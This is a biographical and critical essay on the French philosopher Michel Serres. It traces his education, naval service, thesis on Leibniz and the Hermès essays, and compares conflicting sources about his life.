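# The life and career of the philosopher Michel Serres (1930–2019)

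## From the naval academy to philosophy, 1930–1958

Michel Serres (1930–2019) was a French philosopher and historian of science. He trained in mathematics before he turned to philosophy, wrote his doctoral thesis on Leibniz, and taught at Clermont-Ferrand, Paris and Stanford. In 1990 he was elected to the Académie française, which keeps the official dictionary of French. Late in life he reached a much larger public with books and broadcasts on how digital technology changes knowledge and schooling. The main question his career raises is how far that late work grew out of his early work, and answering it begins with his unusual education.

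### Schools, examinations and sources

After the lycée, the upper secondary school, French pupils may enrol at a university. The more ambitious stay on for preparatory classes, mathematical or literary, and then compete for places at selective schools. One of these, the École navale near Brest in Brittany, trains naval officers. Mathematics is a natural preparation for it because its officers are trained as engineers as well as seamen. *La formation des officiers a l’Ecole navale*, an account of the present course, defines the naval officer as sailor, soldier and engineer at once. Another selective school, the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, trained many French academics and philosophers. Its literary candidates prepare in a class called the khâgne.

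ENS students usually go on to take the agrégation, the national competitive examination used to recruit lycée teachers, which has often led to a university career. In Serres's day, a university chair normally also required the doctorat ès lettres, a higher doctorate with a main and a secondary thesis. Serres passed the agrégation at 24 and earned the doctorate at 37.

Most of what is on record about his youth comes from Serres himself. The fullest account is Serres and Latour (1995), *Conversations on Science, Culture, and Time*, a book of interviews with the sociologist Bruno Latour from around 1991, some forty years after the events. The writer Bertrand Poirot-Delpech gave a second account in his speech welcoming Serres to the Académie in January 1991, *Réponse de M. Bertrand Poirot-Delpech au discours de M. Michel Serres*. He had spent six months reading Serres's books, so a good deal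 of the speech also comes from Serres. Serres's notebooks would be a better source, but they run from 1960 to 1974, after the period covered here. Roland Schaer presents them in a journal issue introduced by Bensaude-Vincent, Korthals Altes and Webb (2024) in *Michel Serres*.

The historian François Dosse spent three years researching *Michel Serres* (2024), the first biography of the philosopher, according to Dosse's publisher. The obituary *Michel Serres, 1930–2019* in the journal *Radical Philosophy* describes French commentary on Serres as extremely scarce and attributes this to his gradual move away from academic philosophy.

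### The Garonne

Serres grew up in Agen, on the river Garonne in south-western France, in a family that made its living on the water. According to a family story, his pregnant mother escaped by boat through an upstairs window during the great flood of 1930.

Accounts of his father's standing differ. Serres told Latour that his father was a fisherman, a gravel dealer and a bargeman. Dosse's publisher calls him a gravel dredger, and Poirot-Delpech describes a line of bargemen-farmers. The *Radical Philosophy* obituary describes a modest peasant family and a father who worked sand on the river, while some reference works say he ran a dredging company. Every version includes the river trade, so that part is well supported. "Peasants" fits the wider family better than the father's own occupation. A "dealer" sells on his own account, so the father quite possibly had a small business, but it can't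 have made the household rich, because Serres said he went to the academy partly for its scholarship, out of economic necessity. His other reason was that a bargeman's son becomes a sailor. Poirot-Delpech adds the oceans Serres had imagined while avidly reading Jules Verne.

Serres also traced his suspicion of the social world to his father, who came from an anticlerical family, enlisted at seventeen in the First World War and converted to Catholicism under shellfire at Verdun. The region was once a stronghold of the Cathars, medieval heretics who believed that an evil power had made the material world, and Serres thought something of their outlook had survived there. He told Latour that his father would have said the social world is in the hands of the powers of evil, and a part of Serres still believed it. According to Poirot-Delpech, his father suffered when Serres came top at school and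 later preferred not to know that he held a chair at the Sorbonne. Serres went on to pass through several of the most selective institutions in France, though he said he distrusted all of them.

When Serres was a small boy, refugees from the Spanish Civil War poured into the south-west of France. The French defeat, the Occupation and the reprisals after the Liberation followed, then the colonial wars in Indochina and Algeria. "I was six for my first dead bodies, twenty-six for the last ones," he told Latour. He argued that his age group had been too young to act and so had taken in the violence passively, and that this explained why few of them went into politics or wrote about it. This is hard to check for a whole generation, but it is consistent with Serres's own character. He disliked polemic, and he told Latour that he had an almost physical horror of belonging to groups, because they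 seemed to him to require the exclusion of outsiders.

### A cadet in 1949

In 1947 Serres entered the advanced mathematics class at a lycée in Bordeaux. Two years later he won a place at the École navale but left almost at once.

Sources disagree about how long Serres stayed at the naval academy, and his interviews with Latour contradict themselves within two pages. Latour first says that Serres began advanced mathematics in 1947 and resigned from the academy in 1949. He then suggests that Serres studied at the academy from 1947 to 1949, and Serres says yes. Both can't be true, because the Bordeaux classes fill those two years. The biographical note for *French Philosopher Michel Serres (in French)*, from the Stanford radio programme Entitled Opinions, gives 1949 as the year he entered. The journalist Jean-Paul Enthoven gives the same year in an interview from the early 1980s, reprinted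 in Italian as Serres (2015), *Riga 35. A cosa serve la filosofia?*. Serres himself says he left in 1949. If the course began in the autumn, as French school years do, he can have stayed for little more than a term, and reference works give one term. The critic Roger-Pol Droit (2019), in *Le philosophe et académicien Michel Serres est mort*, also says he resigned when he had barely been admitted.

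The short stay is therefore much better supported. It also means that *Michel Serres, 1930-2019* (Times Higher Education, 2019) is wrong to say that he initially studied mathematics at the naval academy. He studied it before he entered, in the preparatory class, and after he left, at university in Bordeaux.

It is less clear why he left. Serres told Latour that he did not want to serve cannons and torpedoes. In Droit's lighter account, he realised that he did not want to be a soldier, or to spend his life piloting peaceful cargo ships either. In Poirot-Delpech's speech, Serres first wears his stripes on a ship whose guns stand for absolute evil, and he can only resign. That sounds more like an officer on a first posting than a cadet in his first term, so the speech may have combined two periods of his life. The Italian critic Mario Porro (2019), in *Michel Serres, o della gioia di pensare*,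 dates the renunciation of military life to the Suez crisis of 1956. By then Serres had resigned seven years earlier and was about to serve in the navy or already serving.

An objection to arms is the best attested reason, though nearly all the testimony traces back to one man. The objection was also limited, since Serres later did his military service as an officer, and Poirot-Delpech says he came to accept that some violence is irreducible and that soldiers take charge of it. He also wrote a foreword to Penot (2008), *Les chevaliers de la mer*, an admiring illustrated book about the École navale.

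### Hiroshima and Simone Weil

After leaving the navy, Serres returned to Bordeaux and took a degree in mathematics, which he seems to have loved. He remembered professors of algebra and analysis who could make a whole subject clear with a single gesture. He told Latour that their style, with its quick, elegant proofs and esteem only for invention, had stayed with him as an ideal. He then moved to a khâgne in Paris and turned to philosophy.

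He attributed the second move to the atomic bomb. "Hiroshima remains the sole object of my philosophy," he told Latour. The city was bombed a few weeks before he turned fifteen. Until then, he argued, science had stood on the side of good, with its cures and labour-saving machines. The bomb put it on the other side for the first time, and scientific optimism needed rethinking. He said that older colleagues had given up nuclear physics in the 1950s for reasons of conscience. He also compared himself, "on his own scale", with Ettore Majorana, the Sicilian physicist who vanished in 1938 and who, on one reading of the case, had foreseen the weapon and wanted no part in it. Philosophers of science, meanwhile, went on writing as if laboratories had no connection with war.

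Serres found only one thinker who addressed violence, Simone Weil (1909–1943), a French philosopher who had taught in lycées, worked in factories and written on war, labour and religion. Her *Gravity and Grace*, a selection from her notebooks, came out in 1947. It treats gravity as a metaphor for the forces that pull human conduct downwards, and grace as the only exception to them. Serres said the book had appeared on his table while he was studying mathematics, and he didn't know how it got there. He said he resigned from the academy and then left the sciences largely because of it, and he named Weil as the only philosopher who had really influenced him. Poirot-Delpech repeats the claim and sees her influence in the place Serres's later writing gives to pain and pity. Times Higher Education also attributes his turn to philosophy to her.

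The dates allow this explanation, since the book was available throughout his preparatory classes. But the roles it gives to both Weil and Hiroshima rest on what Serres said decades later. He told Latour that he had moved from science to philosophy "gropingly" in his twenties, and had found reasons for it that grew stronger and more lucid over time. In the same conversation he suggested that he may have come to Weil through the magazine *Esprit*, which family friends passed around. The memory is probably real, but he seems to have constructed the neat causal chain later.

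He also gave a plainer reason, which has some documentary support. He said that mathematics had quickly led him to specifically philosophical questions. In a letter to Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher and historian of the life sciences who became one of his teachers, Serres wrote that he had read Bergson and Plato as a mathematics student and then Bourbaki as a philosophy student. (Bourbaki was a collective of mainly French mathematicians who rebuilt their subject around abstract structures.) The *Radical Philosophy* obituary quotes the letter from Canguilhem's archive. His first dissertation, written in 1954 under the philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard, was on modern algebra, which also fits this account. If Hiroshima had been his only concern from the start, his student work would probably show it. More likely, mathematics gave him his first philosophical problems and violence became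 a subject of his work later, though he may well have worried about it early on.

### The École normale supérieure

Serres entered the ENS in 1952, the same year as Jacques Derrida, and remembered it with loathing. He told Latour that terror reigned there. Powerful groups held hearings at which students had to answer for errors of opinion, and the philosophy professors were often Stalinists. He called the career paths open to students superhighways. The widest was Marxism, followed by phenomenology, the study of experience as it presents itself to consciousness, which came from Edmund Husserl and had been made fashionable in France by Sartre. The third was the social sciences. The fourth was epistemology, which in French usage meant the philosophical study of the sciences through their history. He found it nearly deserted and took it up at first for the sake of peace, comparing it to a monk's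 cell "since nothing was at risk".

Serres found the real excitement among students his own age. The mathematics he had learned in Bordeaux was still continuous, in a way, with that of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. At the ENS, a group of young mathematicians re-educated him in the modern algebra, topology and notion of structure being discussed in the Bourbaki seminar. A structure, in this sense, is a set of relations among elements that are left unspecified. He compared himself to someone in lace and ruffles who walks into a palace while builders are remaking it. The only comparable shock he could name came earlier, when a teacher made him, a left-handed child, write with his right hand. He also went to England around 1953 to read Russell and Wittgenstein, and counted himself among the first in France to study mathematical logic.

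Serres concluded from all this that he was self-taught. He said he had gone through the best schools and never found a mentor. This account seems somewhat overstated. Dosse's publisher describes him as a disciple of Canguilhem before he became a critic, and the *Radical Philosophy* obituary says that he had a particularly privileged relationship with Canguilhem. Serres told Latour that he had learned little from phenomenology, but the obituary notes that he spent much time on Husserl's "The Origin of Geometry" and returned to it periodically until the 1990s. By 1991 he had been at odds with the French philosophical profession for two decades, which very probably influenced his portrayal of himself as a young man alone. His training in both mathematics and philosophy was nonetheless unusual. Few philosophers of his generation had a mathematics degree, and fewer still had learned the new algebra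 from people who were working on it.

In 1955 Serres came second in the philosophy agrégation. Droit records that Canguilhem drily congratulated him by saying that the best candidate always comes second, as Canguilhem himself once had.

### Officer on military service, 1956–1958

After the agrégation, Serres did his military service as a naval officer, serving on several ships from 1956 to 1958. The reference entry *Serres, Michel 1930-* lists the Atlantic, the Suez Canal, Algeria and the Mediterranean among the places he served. France required military service of young men, and the war in Algeria had lengthened it.

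The best-known episode of Serres's naval service is the reopening of the Suez Canal. In his speech welcoming Serres to the Académie, Poirot-Delpech credited him, as a compliment, with reopening it in 1956. Egypt had blocked the canal with sunken ships when Britain, France and Israel attacked that autumn, and full traffic did not resume until April 1957. There is good evidence that Serres served in the canal during those years, but exactly what he did there is much less clear. His remark about seeing his last dead bodies at twenty-six fits the dates, since he turned twenty-six in September 1956.

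Later writers exaggerated Serres's naval career, which consisted of one term as a cadet and about two years as an officer. Enthoven's introduction calls him a sailor by trade in the 1950s, on many seas and several oceans. Poirot-Delpech told him "you are a naval officer" and described him as collecting his degrees almost simultaneously, as if on shore leave, although he had finished them before he went to sea. The blurb of a book of interviews, Serres (2024), *Conversation avec Michel Serres*, lists the École navale, "his life as a naval officer" and then the ENS, wrongly placing his service as an officer before his studies there. The entry *Serres, Michel 1930-* places him in the "French Marines", presumably a mistranslation of *marine*, the French word for navy.

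Serres told Enthoven that his family's experience of seafaring and his own had counted for a great deal in his intellectual life. His books, which are full of straits, currents and ships' passages, support this. He taught philosophy professionally from 1958 onwards, and he drew on images of the sea for the rest of his life.

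## Clermont-Ferrand and the thesis on Leibniz, 1958–1968

When Serres left the navy in 1958, he wanted to do for philosophy what Bourbaki had done for mathematics. He taught for ten years at the University of Clermont-Ferrand, in central France, first as a teaching assistant and then as a lecturer. Jules Vuillemin, a philosopher of mathematics, ran the department. Vuillemin may have mattered to Serres mainly as an employer. According to the obituary *Michel Serres, 1930–2019* in *Radical Philosophy*, the teachers Serres thanked in the prologue to his thesis were Canguilhem, the Hegel scholar Jean Hyppolite and the Leibniz scholar Yvon Belaval.

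### One structure, several models

A small example illustrates the idea Serres started from. On a clock with four hours, numbered 0 to 3, a hand that starts at 3 and moves on two hours stops at 1, so 3 + 2 = 1. A square card can be turned on a table by quarter-turns in the same way. A turn of 270° followed by one of 180° makes 450°, which leaves the card where a turn of 90° would. If 0 stands for no turn, 1 for 90°, 2 for 180° and 3 for 270°, every sum on the clock becomes a correct statement about the card.

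The pattern of relations is the structure, and the clock and the card are two models of it. Whatever follows from the pattern alone holds in both. For instance, any move repeated four times leads back to the start, and a mathematician who has proved this for the pattern needn't prove it again for hours or angles.

The match can also fail. A rectangular card that isn't square has four moves that put it back in its own outline: leave it alone, give it a half-turn, flip it sideways, or flip it top to bottom. Combining any two of these gives one of the four, just as adding two hours on the clock gives another hour. But doing any of the moves twice restores the card, while on the clock 1 + 1 = 2, which is not the starting point, so no pairing of moves with hours makes the two systems agree. Sharing a structure therefore requires much more than a resemblance, and anyone can check whether two systems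 share one.

### From algebra to the whole of knowledge

Serres first worked on mathematical structures in his dissertation for Bachelard, which dealt with certain systems of numbers. According to Roland Schaer, in the journal issue introduced by Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues, Serres drew on algebraists who had moved beyond studying particular sets of numbers and had begun to define structures, such as groups and rings, that apply to numbers and to much else. (The hours on a four-hour clock, for example, form a group under addition.) This made mathematics a single subject again and ended the old ranking in which one branch follows from another, because any branch could now serve as a model for the rest. Serres called moving a structure from one branch to another the export of concepts. By 1961 he was applying the idea well beyond algebra, writing in a notebook that "an explanation is almost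 always an importation."

He filled eighteen of these large, spiral-bound notebooks, getting up early every morning to write. He used them to practise his prose and record ideas, which he summarised at the end of each volume so he could find them later for a class or an article. They also served as a diary, in which he appears lonelier and more troubled than he did in public, but he wanted them published. Schaer, who helped to edit them, finds everything Serres later did already present in them, though a reader who knows the later books can easily get that impression.

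They do contain the argument that led Serres from algebra to other fields of knowledge. He thought that mathematicians had begun to examine the foundations and methods of their subject in its own language, a job philosophers had regarded as theirs, and that astrophysicists had done much the same with space, time and the history of the universe. He concluded that philosophy was now either nothing or everything. If it was nothing, the schools should close and he would put his bag on the deck of some cargo ship. If it was everything, its one remaining task was to look for the structures common to the whole encyclopaedia of knowledge and to follow "transversal paths" through it.

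This is a big step, because in algebra one can write out both sets of sums and compare them, but it is hard to say what would count as the same check for a myth or a legal code. Serres took it anyway, and the notebooks show that it led him to drop the thinking subject, on which Descartes, Kant and Husserl had each founded knowledge, because modern mathematics seemed to him to be thought that did not require one. Then, as molecular biologists began to treat genes as carriers of information, he concluded that things, like people, exchange information among themselves.

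The notebooks also bear on his claim that Hiroshima had made him a philosopher. They show that he was worried about science by 1960 at the latest, though he might not yet have traced the worry to a single event. That year he was reading Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, and he wrote, "Our thoughts are not as broad as our instruments." Lucie Mercier, in the same journal issue, describes him as already preoccupied with technologies that, like nuclear power, spread faster than anyone could decide what they were for.

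### Foucault and the history of truth

Michel Foucault taught at Clermont-Ferrand from 1961 to 1965 while living in Paris. Every week Serres picked him up from the station, and over lunch they talked mainly about *The Order of Things*, the history of the human sciences that Foucault published in 1966. Serres later said he had contributed to it indirectly, which is plausible because their subjects overlapped closely and Foucault afterwards read him carefully.

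Serres and Foucault shared a problem that the philosopher Étienne Balibar calls the history of truth. A true theorem is true at every date, yet somebody proved it at a particular date and in a particular language, and later mathematicians changed what it meant. They both thought that a chronicle of discoveries did not address this problem, and looked for the order underlying knowledge in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Mercier notes that the word "order" has much the same function in Foucault's book as in Serres's thesis.

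Serres gave his answer in "Mathematical Anamneses", an essay he wrote between 1961 and 1966. Anamnesis is Greek for recollection. In Plato's *Meno*, a slave with no schooling works out a result in geometry, and Socrates concludes that the slave has remembered it. Serres argued that mathematicians do something similar with their own past. With each major reorganisation they recast earlier results in more general terms, rather than simply adding new ones, so the old mathematics stays within reach. He wrote that Pericles is infinitely remote from Clemenceau, but Thales is one of Poincaré's closest neighbours. He compared mathematics to a communication line with almost no noise, along which a message can travel for centuries and lose very little. On this view, mathematics produces its own time, and the dated history of events is secondary.

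Foucault took the opposite view. In *The Order of Things*, he argued that each period has an episteme, a framework that determines what can count as knowledge, so that truth depends on its place in history. Mercier (2015), in *Introduction to Serres, ‘Transdisciplinarity as Relative Exteriority’*, adds that Foucault treated the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries as cut off from the present, while Serres read them from the inside and used their ways of thinking again. Foucault still took the essay seriously, and in *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969) he credited Serres with showing that a science acquires several pasts as its present changes. He agreed that mathematics was an exceptional case, but for that reason he thought it a bad example for historians of other sciences.

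Foucault seems to have had the stronger case in this argument. A mathematician can restate Euclid's geometry as a special case of a wider theory, but a historian of medicine can't do that with the four humours, which doctors gave up. But Serres's account fits mathematics well, and mathematics was most of what he needed for Leibniz. Canguilhem drew on the essay in a lecture in Montréal in 1966, so Serres had a reputation among historians of science before he had a doctorate. His relations with Foucault changed soon after he left Clermont-Ferrand for the new university at Vincennes, outside Paris.

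### Did Leibniz have a system?

Serres had meant to write his doctoral thesis on topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with position and nearness and ignores measurement. It became a 900-page study of Leibniz, give or take. In *Le système de Leibniz et ses modèles mathématiques*, Serres (1968) took up the old question of whether Leibniz had a system at all.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) was one of the two inventors of calculus. He also worked on binary arithmetic, logic, law, theology, geology and history, and built a calculating machine. He left thousands of letters and drafts, but no single treatise that sets out all of his thought. Commentators therefore tended to choose one part as the key to the others. In 1900, Bertrand Russell tried to deduce Leibniz's philosophy from a few axioms and attributed the remaining contradictions to Leibniz himself. Louis Couturat also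 began from the logic, and Martial Gueroult from the physics.

Watkin reports in *Michel Serres book excerpt* that Serres thought these readings, taken together, reconstruct Leibniz rather well. Serres did not consider them false, but he objected that each interpreter treated one way into Leibniz's work as the only one.

Serres argued that Leibniz did have a system, and that it was a structure in the algebraists' sense. Leibniz's logic, geometry, metaphysics and theology are all models of this structure, so Serres denied that the theology could be reduced to the logic. He summed this up by saying that the model of Leibniz's system is the system of Leibniz's models. He also borrowed two terms from architecture. He thought earlier commentators had drawn scenographies of Leibniz, which show a building as it looks from one spot, and he set out to draw the ichnography, the ground plan, which has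 no vantage point.

### The ring and its shadows

The best example comes from the geometry of the cone. The Greeks knew the circle, the ellipse, the parabola and the hyperbola as separate curves with separate properties. All four are also slices of a cone, as a lamp, a ring and a wall can show. The light that passes the edge of the ring forms a cone with the lamp at its tip. If the wall is parallel to the ring, the shadow is a circle. If the wall tilts a little, the circle stretches into an ellipse. When the wall is parallel to one of the rays, the shadow opens out into a parabola, because that ray never reaches the wall. If the wall tilts further, the shadow becomes a hyperbola.

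An eye placed at the lamp would see every curve line up exactly behind the ring, even though the curves look unrelated on the wall. The parabola seems to be an exception, since one point of the ring casts no shadow. Leibniz could account for this because he accepted the French geometer Girard Desargues's principle that parallel lines meet at a point infinitely far away, which is where the missing shadow lies.

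Serres found the same arrangement in Leibniz's metaphysics. Leibniz held that the world consists of monads, simple substances without parts, each of which reflects the whole universe from its own position, as travellers see one town differently from different sides. The monads' perceptions differ, as the shadows do, but they correspond because they are all perceptions of the same universe. The arrangement also appears in the theology, where Leibniz argued that suffering and disorder look senseless to human beings but belong to an order God can see. Watkin writes in *Draft entry for a Michel Serres Dictionary* that Serres then applied this idea to Leibniz's own writings, which look unrelated until the reader finds the right point of view.

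The geometry matches the metaphysics here, and Leibniz drew the comparison himself, so Serres was not imposing it. The *Theodicy* of 1710 uses the projections of a circle to explain how one thing can have many different yet exact representations. The theological case is weaker because nobody can take up God's position to confirm that suffering fits into an ordered whole, whereas anyone can check the projections by putting an eye where the lamp is.

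### The fixed point

A cone has only one tip, which seems to conflict with Serres's view that no part of Leibniz's work has priority over the rest. He addressed this problem in the last part of the thesis, on the search for a fixed point.

Descartes had built knowledge on one certainty, "I think", and his followers measure space from one origin. Serres objected that the choice of origin is arbitrary, and he used infinity to argue that no point is special. A pair of scales with finite arms balances at only one point. If the arms are infinitely long, there is as much beam on one side of any point as on the other, so every point can serve as the pivot. Much the same is true of the centre of an infinite solid. Serres therefore thought the great question of the seventeenth century was whether any fixed point exists, and that where to put it was secondary. He even called the Copernican revolution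 trivial by comparison, because Copernicus had only moved the centre from the earth to the sun, and our sun may be to another sun what the earth is to ours.

Each of Leibniz's monads is a centre, but none is the only one. On Serres's reading, the same holds for the disciplines, and knowledge should be pictured as a web that one can enter anywhere, rather than as Descartes's chain hanging from its first link. Watkin says that several commentators have likened this picture to the World Wide Web, and that Serres made the comparison himself in 2011. The cover text of the thesis already presents Leibniz as a forerunner of modern communication networks, so Serres did not invent the connection late in life.

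Jalon (1991), in *M. Serres y el dialogo entre las ciencias*, quotes the closing lines of the thesis, where Serres grants that Leibniz tied his "system of systems" to God's point of view, at infinity, and so wrote only one system. The web without a centre is therefore partly Serres's own idea, which he reached by taking Leibniz's mathematics of the infinite further than Leibniz's theology allowed.

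### Reception

The upheaval of May 1968 delayed the defence until June. Hyppolite, Belaval and Suzanne Bachelard examined the main thesis, with Canguilhem presiding, and Mercier describes their response as admiring on the whole. Canguilhem was much cooler about the secondary thesis. Belaval, the Leibniz specialist, was hardly a neutral judge, since Serres's contrast between Descartes and Leibniz owed a good deal to Belaval's own work. A reviewer in the *Nouvel Observateur* called the book majestic and recommended it to those who accused Serres of "marrying the carp and the rabbit", a French idiom for mixing things that don't go together.

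Some later work on Leibniz adopted Serres's main point. *Monads and Chaos*, an article from 1993, treats each part of Leibniz's writing as a place from which the entire system is visible. It accepts that a reader can enter the system through logic, as Russell did, or through physics, as Gueroult did, and adds that, as Serres might say, any other part would work too.

Robinet, in *Leibniz*, gives a different account of how the philosophy fits together. He thinks Leibniz pursued two lines of metaphysics at once, one in which bodies are real compounds of form and matter, and another in which they are only appearances and simple substances alone are real. Leibniz chose between them partly to suit his correspondent. He also changed his mind, and in 1689 he abandoned a dialogue on mechanics halfway through because he had outgrown its principles while writing it. If Robinet is right, a single plan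 of the system has to include both accounts of bodies, as well as drafts that Leibniz gave up.

Jalon makes the most direct criticism. He admires the thesis and considers it central to Serres's career, but he thinks Serres applied one mathematical model throughout that career. He argues that the model works among the formal sciences, where translation from one to another is easy, but that in the human sciences successful borrowings are unexpected and can rarely be repeated. Jalon thinks Serres makes this problem worse by writing with the assurance of someone completing a proof. In November 1967, when Serres presented some of his work to the French philosophical society, Hyppolite had seen a related difficulty in the way Serres claimed to privilege no field but relied on mathematics to avoid doing so.

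Serres revised his position before Jalon wrote. In a 1974 essay summarising the thesis, he criticised philosophers who judge the sciences from outside and praised Leibniz for speaking from within them. Mercier, who translated the essay, reads this as a turn against structuralism, including Serres's own, because a structural method always keeps some distance from what it describes. Serres thus conceded part of the objection, but he did not show how borrowing in the human sciences could be made reliable.

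Watkin offers a better defence, pointing out that Serres's comparisons rest on laborious formal work. Readers of the later, more literary books don't see this work and so find the comparisons vague. His point holds for the thesis, which has footnotes throughout and stays close to the texts. Serres also had an advantage there that he would not have again, because Leibniz had written both the geometry and the metaphysics and had compared them himself. When Serres later looked for thermodynamics in Zola's novels, he had to supply both the comparison and the evidence for it himself.

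## The Hermès books, the Sorbonne, Stanford and the Académie française, 1968–1991

Between 1969 and 1980 Serres published five volumes of essays named after Hermes, the Greek messenger god. Having finished with Leibniz, he looked for structures shared by the work of writers, painters and scientists who had often never heard of one another.

### Five volumes

The first volume, *La communication*, almost certainly appeared in 1969. Droit gives that year in *Le philosophe et académicien Michel Serres est mort*, as does Lucie Mercier, who cites the publisher's edition in the journal issue introduced by Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues. Poirot-Delpech dated the series from 1968, but that was the year of Serres's thesis, and the two are easy to confuse. Most of the essays date from the 1960s. In one, Serres looks for geometrical patterns in Foucault's history of madness. The book's main idea is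 that knowledge consists of messages and the routes they travel.

In *L'interférence* (1972) Serres denied that any science rules the others. Each takes concepts from its neighbours and passes on its own. His model was a road interchange, which has no centre, and he thought innovation now depended on such junctions. When he described the model to the French philosophical society in 1967, Canguilhem asked him where the queen was in such a philosophy, and then what its practical purpose was. Serres admitted that he had not thought about the purpose, but said that anyone who wanders in a forest ends up drawing a map.

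*La traduction* (1974) follows structures as they pass between the sciences, philosophy and art. In one essay Serres compares a 1784 picture of a London brewer's yard, full of beams, horses and pulleys, with Turner's paintings of fire and steam, and concludes that Turner "translates" the new physics of heat. Turner could have done this without reading any physics, because he could see the engines. Another essay is about thanatocracy, or rule by death, Serres's term for the alliance of research, industry and states with nuclear weapons. So by the early 1970s his published work dealt explicitly with Hiroshima, which he later called the sole object of his philosophy.

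The fourth volume, *La distribution*, is about disorder and came out in 1977, though Mercier's notes give 1978. Serres had begun with algebra, where everything has its place, but he now pictured the world as a cloud of scattered elements in which order is local and rare. *Le passage du Nord-Ouest* (1980) is named after the sea route between the Atlantic and the Pacific through the Canadian Arctic, a maze of channels that ice often blocks. Serres used it as an image of the route between the exact sciences and the humanities, which exists but is winding and can change from year to year. He wanted to carry results from one to the other, but his view of how they differ made that aim awkward. As Poirot-Delpech summarized it, nobody can cheat in the exact sciences, not even God, whereas in the human sciences, on Serres's view, everyone cheats and changes the rules during the game.

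### The third man

In 1959, a friend lent Serres *Science and Information Theory*, by the physicist Léon Brillouin. In information theory, noise is whatever disturbs a message between sender and receiver. Serres applied this idea to Plato's dialogues in an essay in the first Hermès volume.

Serres argued that the two parties to a debate are on the same side against noise, however fiercely they disagree. If they argue over a bad telephone line, for example, each has to make out the other's words through the crackle and allow for the other's accent and mumbling. They take turns as sender and receiver, so both need the line to work. Serres called the noise the "third man" and concluded that two speakers can converse only by jointly excluding him.

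He then extended the argument to mathematics. When a teacher draws a lumpy circle on a blackboard, the pupils ignore the lumps, just as they ignore the differences between her letter *a* and their own. They recognize the same circle or the same letter in many imperfect copies by treating the imperfections as noise. Ignoring noise therefore both makes conversation possible and produces abstract forms, and Serres thought this was why Plato, the philosopher of ideal forms, wrote dialogues.

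The first half of this argument is very strong, since people must understand each other even to quarrel. The second half is more speculative. It explains how people agree to overlook a badly drawn circle, but not why the perfect circle has its properties. Calling noise a "man" is also risky, because static has no intentions and, unlike a person whom two others shut out of a conversation, does not suffer when an engineer filters it out.

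Serres explored this double meaning in *Le Parasite* (1980). The French word can mean a scrounger, an organism that lives off another, or static on a radio. He started from La Fontaine's fable of the town rat and the country rat, who are feasting on a rich man's leftovers when a noise at the door sends them running. The rats live off their host, and the noise interrupts them. By then Serres no longer thought it possible to remove the third party. He argued that every relation has someone or something living off it, and that an interruption may force the others into a new and more complex arrangement. In the same journal issue as Mercier, Massimiliano Simons connects Serres's ideas about noise with the biologist Henri Atlan's interpretation of Brillouin.

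### From the boiler to the novel

The other well-known argument of these years begins with an 1824 treatise on steam engines by the French engineer Sadi Carnot. Carnot showed that an engine needs both a hot boiler and a cold condenser, and that it does work as heat passes from one to the other, much as a mill does work as water falls. In the modern formula, the largest share of the heat that can become work is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*c and *T*h are the temperatures of the condenser and boiler, measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 400 kelvin (127 °C) and a condenser at 300 (27 °C), the limit is a quarter. If both are at 400, the engine does no work, however much heat it contains. If nobody stokes the boiler, the two temperatures converge and the engine stops.

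Serres thought this changed the idea of a machine. Levers and clocks pass on motion from another source, while an engine produces motion from a difference. He reduced the engine to a few parts: a store, a difference between two poles, a flow from one to the other, and gradual exhaustion. He then looked for these parts elsewhere in the nineteenth century and after.

In Marx, capital is the store, the difference is between those who own it and those who have only their labour to sell, and that difference makes money and goods circulate. In Freud, energy builds up in the unconscious and presses for discharge. In Bergson, plants store the sun's energy and animals release it in movement. Serres wrote a whole book on Zola, *Feux et signaux de brume* (1975). The twenty novels of the Rougon-Macquart cycle follow a family whose flaw passes down through the generations and spends itself in drink, money,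 sex and crime. The novels are also full of actual boilers and stills, and *La Bête humaine* ends with a driverless locomotive racing through the night.

Some of these cases are stronger than others. Bergson discussed the physics of heat by name, so his link with Carnot's science is explicit. Freud took much of his vocabulary of energy from the physiology he had studied. Zola, as Poirot-Delpech pointed out, kept up with the research of his time. That helps Serres by explaining how the physics could have entered the novels, but it also makes the discovery less surprising, since it may be a case of ordinary influence. Marx is the weakest of the four. He wrote at length about steam power in factories, but class differences don't behave like temperature differences. On his account, the gap between owners and workers widens as the system runs, whereas the temperature gap in an engine left to itself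 would shrink. Serres could reply that someone keeps stoking the boiler, but if the comparison can be adjusted that freely, it is hard to say what would count against it.

### Bachelard and Canguilhem

Reading a novel and a treatise on engines together went against the teaching of Gaston Bachelard, who had supervised Serres's first dissertation. Bachelard held that science advances by breaking with everyday experience, myth and image. In his view, a chemist had to stop dreaming about flames before he could understand combustion. Bachelard loved images and wrote several books about the poetry of fire, water and air, but he kept those books separate from his books on science.

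Serres had two main objections to Bachelard, which he later set out for Latour. The first was that Bachelard was out of date. His "new scientific spirit" rested on non-Euclidean geometry, which was hardly new, and it left out information theory and Hiroshima. The second was that Bachelard had turned a division between subjects into a moral one, treating science as alert and hardworking and the imagination as lazy. Serres thought a poem by Verlaine needed as much rigour as a theorem. In an essay reprinted in *L'interférence*, he went further and read Bachelard's catalogue of the obstacles to scientific thinking as a list of the seven deadly sins. Serres was partly unfair, because Bachelard never claimed that poetry was easy or worthless. But Bachelard's scheme does not easily account for someone like Leibniz, who used images to do science.

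*L'interférence* grew out of the secondary thesis that Serres defended in June 1968, in which he proposed a "new new scientific spirit". Canguilhem, who had succeeded Bachelard at the Sorbonne, wrote the official report. According to Mercier, Canguilhem and his fellow examiner Roger Martin found the work "more bold than demonstrative". They thought Serres tried to prove too much with too little argument and that his language was too metaphorical. Canguilhem added that Serres could have found a fairer tone for a man whose work he hoped to extend. Over the following years Canguilhem drew away from Serres, and he ended their friendship in 1976 with a short, bitter letter.

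The reason Canguilhem gave in public was Serres's ingratitude to Bachelard. He was surely sincere, as he took intellectual debts very seriously. But the essay on the seven sins had been in print for at least four years when he wrote the letter, so ingratitude can hardly be the whole explanation. The historian Marcos Camolezi, whom Mercier cites, adds an institutional motive. Canguilhem ran the Paris institute for the history of science and wanted to make the subject a proper discipline. For a while he saw Serres as the person who might carry this on, but Serres had no wish to settle in one discipline.

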